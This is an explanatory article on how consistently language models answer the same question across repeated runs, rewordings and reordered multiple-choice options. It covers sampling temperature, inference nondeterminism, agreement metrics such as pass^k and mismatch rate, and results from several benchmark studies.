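# Consistency of Language Model Answers Across Samples and Paraphrases as Models Scale

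## What does it mean for a language model to agree with itself?

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question, and generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most systems choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-agreement, or consistency, is how often a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, when a question is repeated, reworded, or has its multiple-choice options reordered.

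How well anyone can predict a model's answer depends on how consistently the model answers. When its answers vary, even someone who knows the model perfectly can only guess which one will come next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with good average performance is of limited value to people who can't anticipate when it will succeed.

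### From a prompt to a spread of answers

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the reply so far. A sampler picks one token and appends it, and the model computes again, until the sampler picks a special token that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, writes in this form:

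p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model can give the same answer in many different replies, such as "18", "The answer is $18" and a page of working that ends in 18. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that end in it, and the probabilities of all the answers make up the model's output distribution for the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum exactly for long replies, so researchers estimate it by sending the prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

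A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the sampling is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens, and higher values spread them more evenly. At zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

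### The stages of training

Training sets the probabilities in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text and often doesn't answer questions at all. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" with another question, about the capital of Germany. The book also shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The completion correctly names George W. Bush, then moves on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as an answer before comparing a base model's answers.

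Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example replies, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two whole replies is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the better one and less likely to produce replies like the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgements with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests.

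The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient reference case because its developers released the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Building the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and the later stages took about nine days.

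That order is common but far from universal. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put reinforcement learning before DPO. One line of Olmo 3 models goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, several laboratories now train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. A finding about the effect of DPO therefore describes DPO at a particular point in a particular recipe.

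### Where the variation comes from

The obvious source of disagreement between a model's answers is random sampling, which occurs whenever the temperature is above zero. Experimenters measure its effect by sending exactly the same prompt repeatedly.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even under greedy decoding, because the reworded question is a different prompt with its own output distribution. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, and on average the models gave more than one answer to about 15–30% of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) used deterministic decoding throughout to keep sampling chance out of such comparisons.

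Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question also changes the prompt, along with the letter assigned to each option. If a model tends to choose A whatever option it labels, shuffling the options will reveal that tendency. A consistency test has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters, because a model that keeps choosing "Paris" must answer with a different letter when Paris moves.

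The last source is the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model. Greedy decoding should give identical replies but often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, Horace He traced most of these differences to server load. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, load varies unpredictably, which changes the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together.

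Engineers can remove this variation, but the deterministic mode in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) slows SGLang, a widely used serving program, by about 34% on average. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable even above temperature zero. Getting the same reply from a fixed seed doesn't show that the model agrees with itself, because the seed repeats one draw from a distribution that may be as wide as ever.

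### Measuring agreement

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent samples agree if both land on the first answer, both on the second or both on the third:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

So they agree 54% of the time. In general the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σp². Faghih and colleagues report its complement, 1 − Σp², as a disagreement rate.

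The modal answer is the most frequent answer, and the modal share is the fraction of samples with that answer, which is 0.7 here. The best guess for the model's next answer is the modal answer, and this guess will be right 70% of the time.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the spread in bits. It is about 1.16 bits for this example, compared with zero if the answer never varied and 1.58 bits if the three answers were equally likely. Entropy can be calculated over final answers (answer entropy) or over next-token probabilities during generation (token entropy), so a reader has to check which is meant. A model that writes a different derivation each time but always arrives at 18 has high token entropy but zero answer entropy.

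Entropy is much more sensitive than agreement to a long tail of rare answers. If the modal share is 0.7 and a single other answer has the remaining 0.3, agreement is 58% and entropy is 0.88 bits. If the modal share stays at 0.7 but the remaining 0.3 is split evenly among thirty answers, agreement falls only to 49%, while entropy rises to 2.35 bits.

Summing the squares of the observed answer shares also overstates agreement with few samples, because it counts each sample as agreeing with itself. Ten samples from the 0.7/0.2/0.1 distribution would show about 59% agreement on average, although the true rate is 54%. Comparing only distinct pairs of samples removes this error.

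Lowering the temperature to 0.5, applied to whole answers, makes the exponent 1/τ equal to 2. Each probability is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares, 0.54, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Agreement rises to about 83% and entropy drops to about 0.51 bits, with no further training.

Real samplers apply temperature to each token in turn, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove is different from applying it to whole replies. Suppose a model has three possible two-token replies, "ab" with probability 0.4, "ba" with 0.3 and "bb" with 0.3. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies raises the probability of "ab", the modal reply, to 0.47. Applying it token by token instead favors "b" as the opening token, because "b" starts with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for "a". The probability of "ab" then falls to 0.31, and it is no longer the modal reply.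 Low temperature usually makes a model more consistent, but here agreement falls slightly, from 34.0% to 33.4%. Greedy decoding would open with "b" and never produce "ab", so the greedy answer need not be the modal one.

The main measure of consistency across rewordings is the mismatch rate, which Faghih and colleagues define as the share of questions whose answer in the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases. It can be high even when accuracy is unchanged. If rewording changes ten answers in a hundred from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the mismatch rate is 20%. The measure also misses some instability, because a question whose paraphrases split five to four still counts as a match if the original answer is the same as the majority's.

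Tasks with a pass or fail outcome have two measures of their own. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time (pass^3) is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is about 98%.

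Over a set of tasks, pass^k must be computed for each task and then averaged, so it can differ between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have 50% accuracy, but the first has a pass^3 of 50% and the second has 12.5%. Rabanser and colleagues base much of their case against accuracy scores on this contrast between predictable and random failure. However, pass^k counts only repeated success, so an agent that fails a task the same way every time scores zero on it, even though it always agrees with itself.

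### Agreement, accuracy and majority voting

Agreement and correctness are also distinct for ordinary questions. The table compares the chance that two samples agree with the chance that one sample is right. The last column shows the result of taking the most common answer from many samples.

| Answers to one question | Two samples agree | One sample is right | Majority of many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
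| Always the right answer | 100% | 100% | Right |
| Always the same wrong answer | 100% | 0% | Wrong |
| Divided 0.7/0.2/0.1, with the 0.7 answer right | 54% | 70% | Right |
| Divided 0.7/0.2/0.1, with the 0.2 answer right | 54% | 20% | Wrong |

Agreement alone doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Error-incoherence, which is also used in the discussion of reasoning models, is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between samples rather than from a repeated mistake.

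Grading answers before comparing them can mix agreement with accuracy. On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues label each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted and compare the labels, so two different wrong answers count as agreeing. In the last row of the table, this would raise agreement from 54% to 68%, because the two wrong answers would share one label with a combined probability of 0.8. For mathematics problems, they also report figures that count different wrong numbers as disagreeing.

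The final column describes a method with a confusing name. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use "self-consistency" to mean majority voting over samples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 replies at a moderate temperature, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when varied, tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach different answers. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or open-ended advice.

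Voting is a way of finding the model's most common answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats it as a sampling estimate of the model's answer distribution, which becomes more reliable with more samples. More samples therefore help in the third row of the table but hurt in the fourth, where a single sample has a 20% chance of being right and a vote has less. Voting also doesn't help a model that agrees with itself perfectly, because every sample gives the same answer.

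## How often does a model repeat its answer when the same prompt is sent again?

Even at temperature zero, rounding and server load can change a model's reply to a repeated prompt. Horace He explains how this happens and tests a fix in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

### Why greedy decoding varies

A model computes its token probabilities from very long sums, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits at each step. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. If the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

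Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives results identical to the last bit, because the software normally fixes the order in which the GPU's many parallel cores combine their work. Horace He therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order of addition is random because the cores finish at unpredictable times.

The order in which numbers are added changes when the batch size changes. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add up its numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single request's sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the last digits of the result. A server that received the same set of requests again would produce identical replies, but users can't control what other users send.

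He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The model produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

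The chance that two replies match can't exceed the share of the most common reply, so any two of these would be identical less than 8% of the time. But Queens is part of New York City, so the first split changed the wording without changing the fact. Counting distinct replies can make a model look much less consistent than it is on the question asked.

He's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It requires changing three operations that contain long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest to change. The usual software divides a long context into however many pieces will keep the processor's cores busy. He fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a context of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

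With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generating them was slower. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, the standard software generated 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on He's work.

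Batch invariance doesn't ensure that different machines give the same reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change greedy replies significantly. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token could change the working that follows and eventually affect accuracy. Some hosted models also ignore a temperature setting of zero, so a user who chooses it may not be getting greedy decoding.

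### Ten tries at a multiple-choice question

Most people use models at temperatures above zero, where random sampling adds variation to the answers. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on multiple-choice questions, where answers are easy to compare. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge and has four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question ten times at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A question counted as consistent if the model picked the same option at least nine times out of ten.

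Most of the small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) were consistent on 50–85% of questions, usually only at a low temperature. Three medium-sized models (roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters), tested only on MMLU-Redux, were consistent on 96–99%. The table shows MMLU-Redux results for some of the models.

| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Average accuracy at 0.3 | Average accuracy at 1.0 |
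|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Temperature strongly affects the small models' consistency but barely affects that of Llama 3.3 70B. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly chose the same wrong option for 18% of the questions and was inconsistent on only about 2%, so asking again would reveal almost none of its errors. Consistent errors were even more common for Mistral 7B Instruct on MedQA. At the same temperature, it answered 79% of the questions consistently, but only 29% of those consistent answers were right.

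Pinhanez and colleagues chose nine out of ten to stand for a 99% chance of giving the same answer. The test is looser than that. A model with a modal share of 99% would pass it 99.6% of the time, but a modal share of 90% would still pass 74% of the time, since

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.74

The model would therefore give a different answer about one time in ten to some of the questions in the "consistent" column.

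The figures also come mostly from runs that stopped after three tokens, enough for an answer letter but not for any reasoning steps, according to the longer preprint, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). Pinhanez and colleagues add that larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions in training, which could inflate their consistency. The published tables also appear to contain some mistakes. On MMLU-Redux, for example, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family has exactly the same figures as an 8-billion-parameter one at all three temperatures. The gap between the small and medium models is far too wide for such an error to explain, but small differences between individual models don't deserve much weight.

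### Repeated runs of current models

Some, but not all, more recent models are very consistent when choosing from a short list. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the profiles of 340 US survey participants. Each model predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines ten times, replying with a single number, at a temperature of 0.2.

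Huang and Lee report agreement between the runs as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the runs always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would if the answers were shuffled among the respondents. On ordered scales like the ones in this survey, alpha penalizes a change from "strongly agree" to "disagree" more than a change from "strongly agree" to "agree".

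Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two questions, one about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety and the other about whether vaccines are safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on the first and 0.60 on the second.

Two runs can agree most of the time and still have an alpha of only 0.60. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's most common prediction was "strongly agree" for 68% of the respondents and "agree" for the rest. Two answers drawn at random from that mix would differ 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44%, of the time. If the individual runs had roughly the same mix, an alpha of 0.60 means that two runs differed for the same respondent about 17% of the time and agreed about 83% of the time. The score is low partly because the model predicted similar answers for nearly everyone, so two runs would often agree by chance.

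The more consistent models weren't necessarily more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4% actually did.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found similar stability in forecasts. A model received the same input three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in its forecasts came from differences between the survey responses, and about 4% came from differences between repeated calls with the same input.

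Models can give consistent answers without a low temperature. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran four frontier models at a temperature of 1.0. The models chose between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a guaranteed payment of between 5 and 15 tokens (a game currency, not pieces of text). Each model faced each of the eleven payments 50 times, and the researchers estimated the payment it valued as much as the gamble. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. By this measure Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although a sentence in the paper calls it the most stable.

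Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models answer more consistently because they are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose the larger amount. If so, the near-perfect repetition may not extend to questions that can't be answered with such a rule.

Models appear to repeat their answers much less in open-ended work. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), models read a collection of customer comments and listed the main themes. The paper measures "theme churn", roughly the share of themes that changes from one run to the next. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest churn of the models that qualified for comparison, at 0.62, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.71. Fable's churn rose with the amount of material, from 0.55 for 100 comments to 0.73 for 5,000. The themes that recurred kept the same order of importance, so the instability was in which themes the models listed. Churn and alpha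 aren't on a common scale, and churn also depends on the method for deciding whether two differently worded themes match. Even so, someone who ran the analysis twice would get two substantially different lists.

These experiments mostly repeat a prompt over a short period, whereas people come back to a chatbot over weeks. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of them but clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. This is evidence that ordinary users encounter such failures, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Full Fact's criterion for consistency also covers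 questions asked in different ways, which is a separate source of variation.

The model itself may change over longer periods. Huang and Lee repeated their survey prompts one to two months later under the same model names. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had moved closer to the real distribution of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had moved further from it. Huang and Lee couldn't tell whether the companies had updated the models or the runs varied.

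### What a single run per question hides

Evaluators often ask each question once and report the percentage right. That can be a good estimate of average accuracy, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out over many questions. But it gives almost no information about whether the model would get the same questions right if asked again.

Take a test of 1,000 questions on which a model always gets 500 right and has an even chance on each of the other 500. Its expected score is 75%. The standard deviation between runs is

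√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

so the score would look very stable. Yet between any two runs, about 250 questions would switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Over five runs, the model would get only about 52% of the questions right every time.

Pinhanez and colleagues found the same pattern. At a temperature of 1.0, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across ten runs, although the model was inconsistent on half the questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found a spread of 0.1 to 0.6 points over five runs. A spread this small supports comparing average scores, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Average scores aren't stable for every model, either. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026)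 found standard deviations below three points in many of its tests of open models, but MiniMax-M2.5 varied substantially more than the others.

Requiring a model to succeed in every run can also change how it ranks against others. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, from the newsletter tairc, summarizes a 2026 preprint that tested 16 models on 100 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. The average success rate was up to 17.8 points higher than the share of problems solved in every run, and some closely matched models swapped places when ranked by that share instead.

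The gap persists among the best current models, even on easy questions. Google researchers built Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from questions that people find simple. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. The best of them reached 92.4% on the stricter measure (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Part of the drop comes from the variants rather than repetition. For agents, whose results can vary widely between attempts, *AutoLab* (2026) recommends averaging at least three trials when a model is erratic.

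Single runs are least useful for finding rare answers. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that for some questions, such as one from a person in distress, a single harmful reply is unacceptable. If a model gives such a reply once in 100 times, one run has a 99% chance of missing it and ten runs have a 90% chance. An evaluator would need about 300 runs of the prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

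## How much do answers change when a question is reworded or its options are reordered?

Repeated runs keep the prompt fixed, but people phrase the same question in different ways. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues (cited by Faghih and colleagues) showed that pretrained language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual queries. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes that didn't alter a prompt's meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

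Because gains and losses can cancel out in an average, Faghih and colleagues designed their experiment to count changes in individual answers.

### Rewording factual and mathematical questions

Faghih and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question several times. For some rewrites, they told it to change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms. For others, they told it to use a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

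Each rewrite then had to pass three filters. The first removed rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the rewrite and the original asked for exactly the same thing. In the third, a separate model trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another checked that each version implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of about eight rewrites per question passed all three filters. Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% of the GSM8K pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

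Thirteen models, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-4.1, answered every version with deterministic decoding. For mathematics, the researchers compared final answers after converting equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 to one format. For factual questions, four judge models labeled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three judges agreed. Rounding and server load could still cause a little of the disagreement in OpenAI-hosted models.

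Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Individual answers were much less stable. The mismatch rate, which is how often the majority answer across paraphrases differs from the original answer, reached 23%, and for some models more than 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. The table shows results for five of the models on TruthfulQA.

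| Model | Right on original wording | Majority answer right | Mismatch rate | Right on at least one wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.6% | 63.1% | 11.7% | 74.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

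The accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B didn't change, because their gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1's gains and losses on SimpleQA nearly cancelled out too, and its score rose by 0.1 points. The published rates imply that, out of 1,040 questions, rewording turned 45 right answers into failures and 46 failures into right answers. On another 54 questions, the model switched between a wrong answer and no attempt, which doesn't affect accuracy. Altogether, the majority label differed from the original on 145 questions, or 13.9%.

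Rewording also affected whether models attempted an answer. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording. The share rose to 66% when each question was labeled by the majority result across its paraphrases.

For the stronger models, mismatch rates were lower on mathematics. GPT-4.1's rate on GSM8K was 3.1%, with two different wrong numbers counted as a match. Counting them as a mismatch barely changes the rate for GPT-4.1, which makes few mistakes. For Qwen3 0.6B, the chance that two wordings of a GSM8K question get different answers rises from 23% to 42%.

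Faulty paraphrases may explain much of the remaining disagreement on easy mathematics for the best models, but little of it for the weaker Llama 3 8B. When GPT-5 also had to approve every GSM8K paraphrase, the filters' agreement with the annotators rose from 92% to about 98%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B.

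The 47% figure, however, may be too low. It comes from Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, and more detailed rates in the paper's appendix imply that about 65% of that model's paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. Larger models and models in reasoning mode had lower mismatch rates on average, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated mismatches.

A drop in accuracy after rewording can suggest that a model memorized the benchmark's wording during training. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorization alone can't explain their results, because models often failed on the original question and succeeded on a paraphrase.

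*On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* reports that on some benchmarks, such as the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between correct and incorrect depending on the prompt, but accuracy stayed stable because the changes offset each other.

The evidence on which models are most sensitive to wording is mixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues analyzed 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. *Promptception* (2025) tested 61 types of prompt on ten models that handle both images and text, and found that proprietary models were more sensitive to phrasing than open ones.

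### Right on one wording, right on all of them

The last two columns of the table give a range for each model. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 86% in at least one wording and 59% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the highest figure as an estimate of the model's knowledge and the lowest as an estimate of its reliable knowledge. They argue that a model is very unlikely to get a free-form answer right by luck, since a question about a capital city, for example, has thousands of possible answers.

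That argument is weaker for questions with only a few plausible answers, especially when the model gets about nine tries. The range also depends on the number of wordings, because each extra wording can only raise the "at least one" figure and lower the "every" figure. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly would get all nine right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The range is useful for comparing models on the same set of paraphrases, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

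*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both repeated and varied questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. A variant might rename the people or objects, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times at their providers' default settings. The strictest score is the chance that 16 replies, four to each prompt in a family, are all correct.

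This score is very sensitive to single failures. If a model gets c of its six replies to a prompt right, the chance that four replies drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five right replies this is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four prompts, so one mistake in 24 replies reduces it from 100% to 33%.

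| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one prompt | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly any of the drop from the first column to the last came from repetition. Requiring four correct replies instead of one lowered its score by 0.3 points, and requiring success on all four prompts lowered it by another 5 points. It mostly failed the same few prompts every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries and half from prompts with mixed results.

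The variants also aren't strict paraphrases, and some have different correct answers from the original, so a model can pass one and fail another without contradicting itself. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably a model succeeds at one kind of simple task, which is related to, but different from, how consistently it agrees with itself.

Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. If failures had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, on the strictest measure, and its actual score was only about three points higher. A model lacking the skill a family tests should have failed several of its prompts together. Yet different models often failed the same prompt. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. That variant accounted for 78 failed replies, compared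 with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Some variants are evidently harder for current models, even though human reviewers checked that the task was the same.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday questions. Most of the wrong answers (73%) were errors in interpreting images. On text-only families, the top nine models scored 83–97% on the strictest measure. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated attempts. Individual raters, who couldn't use calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the top models' scores for a single try.

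### Questions that invite a yes

Some wording changes push answers in a predictable direction. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models on yes-or-no questions reworded in four ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with antonyms, adding phrases that seek agreement, and adding stronger phrases of the same kind.

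Many of the models were more likely to answer "yes" when a question included a phrase that seeks agreement, such as "isn't it?" They were especially prone to inconsistency when questions used antonyms. For example, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Thames should answer "no" when asked whether it is shorter. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction, but a program that only compared the two replies would count them as agreeing.

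A tendency to say "yes" can also go unnoticed in an average score. If half the correct answers in a test are "yes", the tendency raises a model's score on that half and lowers it on the other. Takayama and colleagues found signs of some of these tendencies in pretrained models, and later training didn't fully remove them.

Unlike a plain paraphrase, a phrase that seeks agreement shows which answer the speaker expects. A person might reasonably treat that as weak evidence on a matter of opinion, but it shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, such as how long a river is.

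### Option letters and positions

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can reorder the options without changing a word of the question. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT this way on five benchmarks. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, the study found that reordering could reduce performance by 13–75%.

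Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured how strongly 20 models favored particular options. For six of the models, they also report scores with the correct answer in the same place in every question. Meta's Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with the options in their usual order. Its score rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, it chose A 35% of the time and D 16%.

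Two biases could produce this pattern. A model with position bias tends to choose the option in a particular place in the list, such as the first, while a model with letter bias (Zheng and colleagues call it token bias) tends to choose the option with a particular letter, such as A. An ordinary question can't distinguish them because A always comes first.

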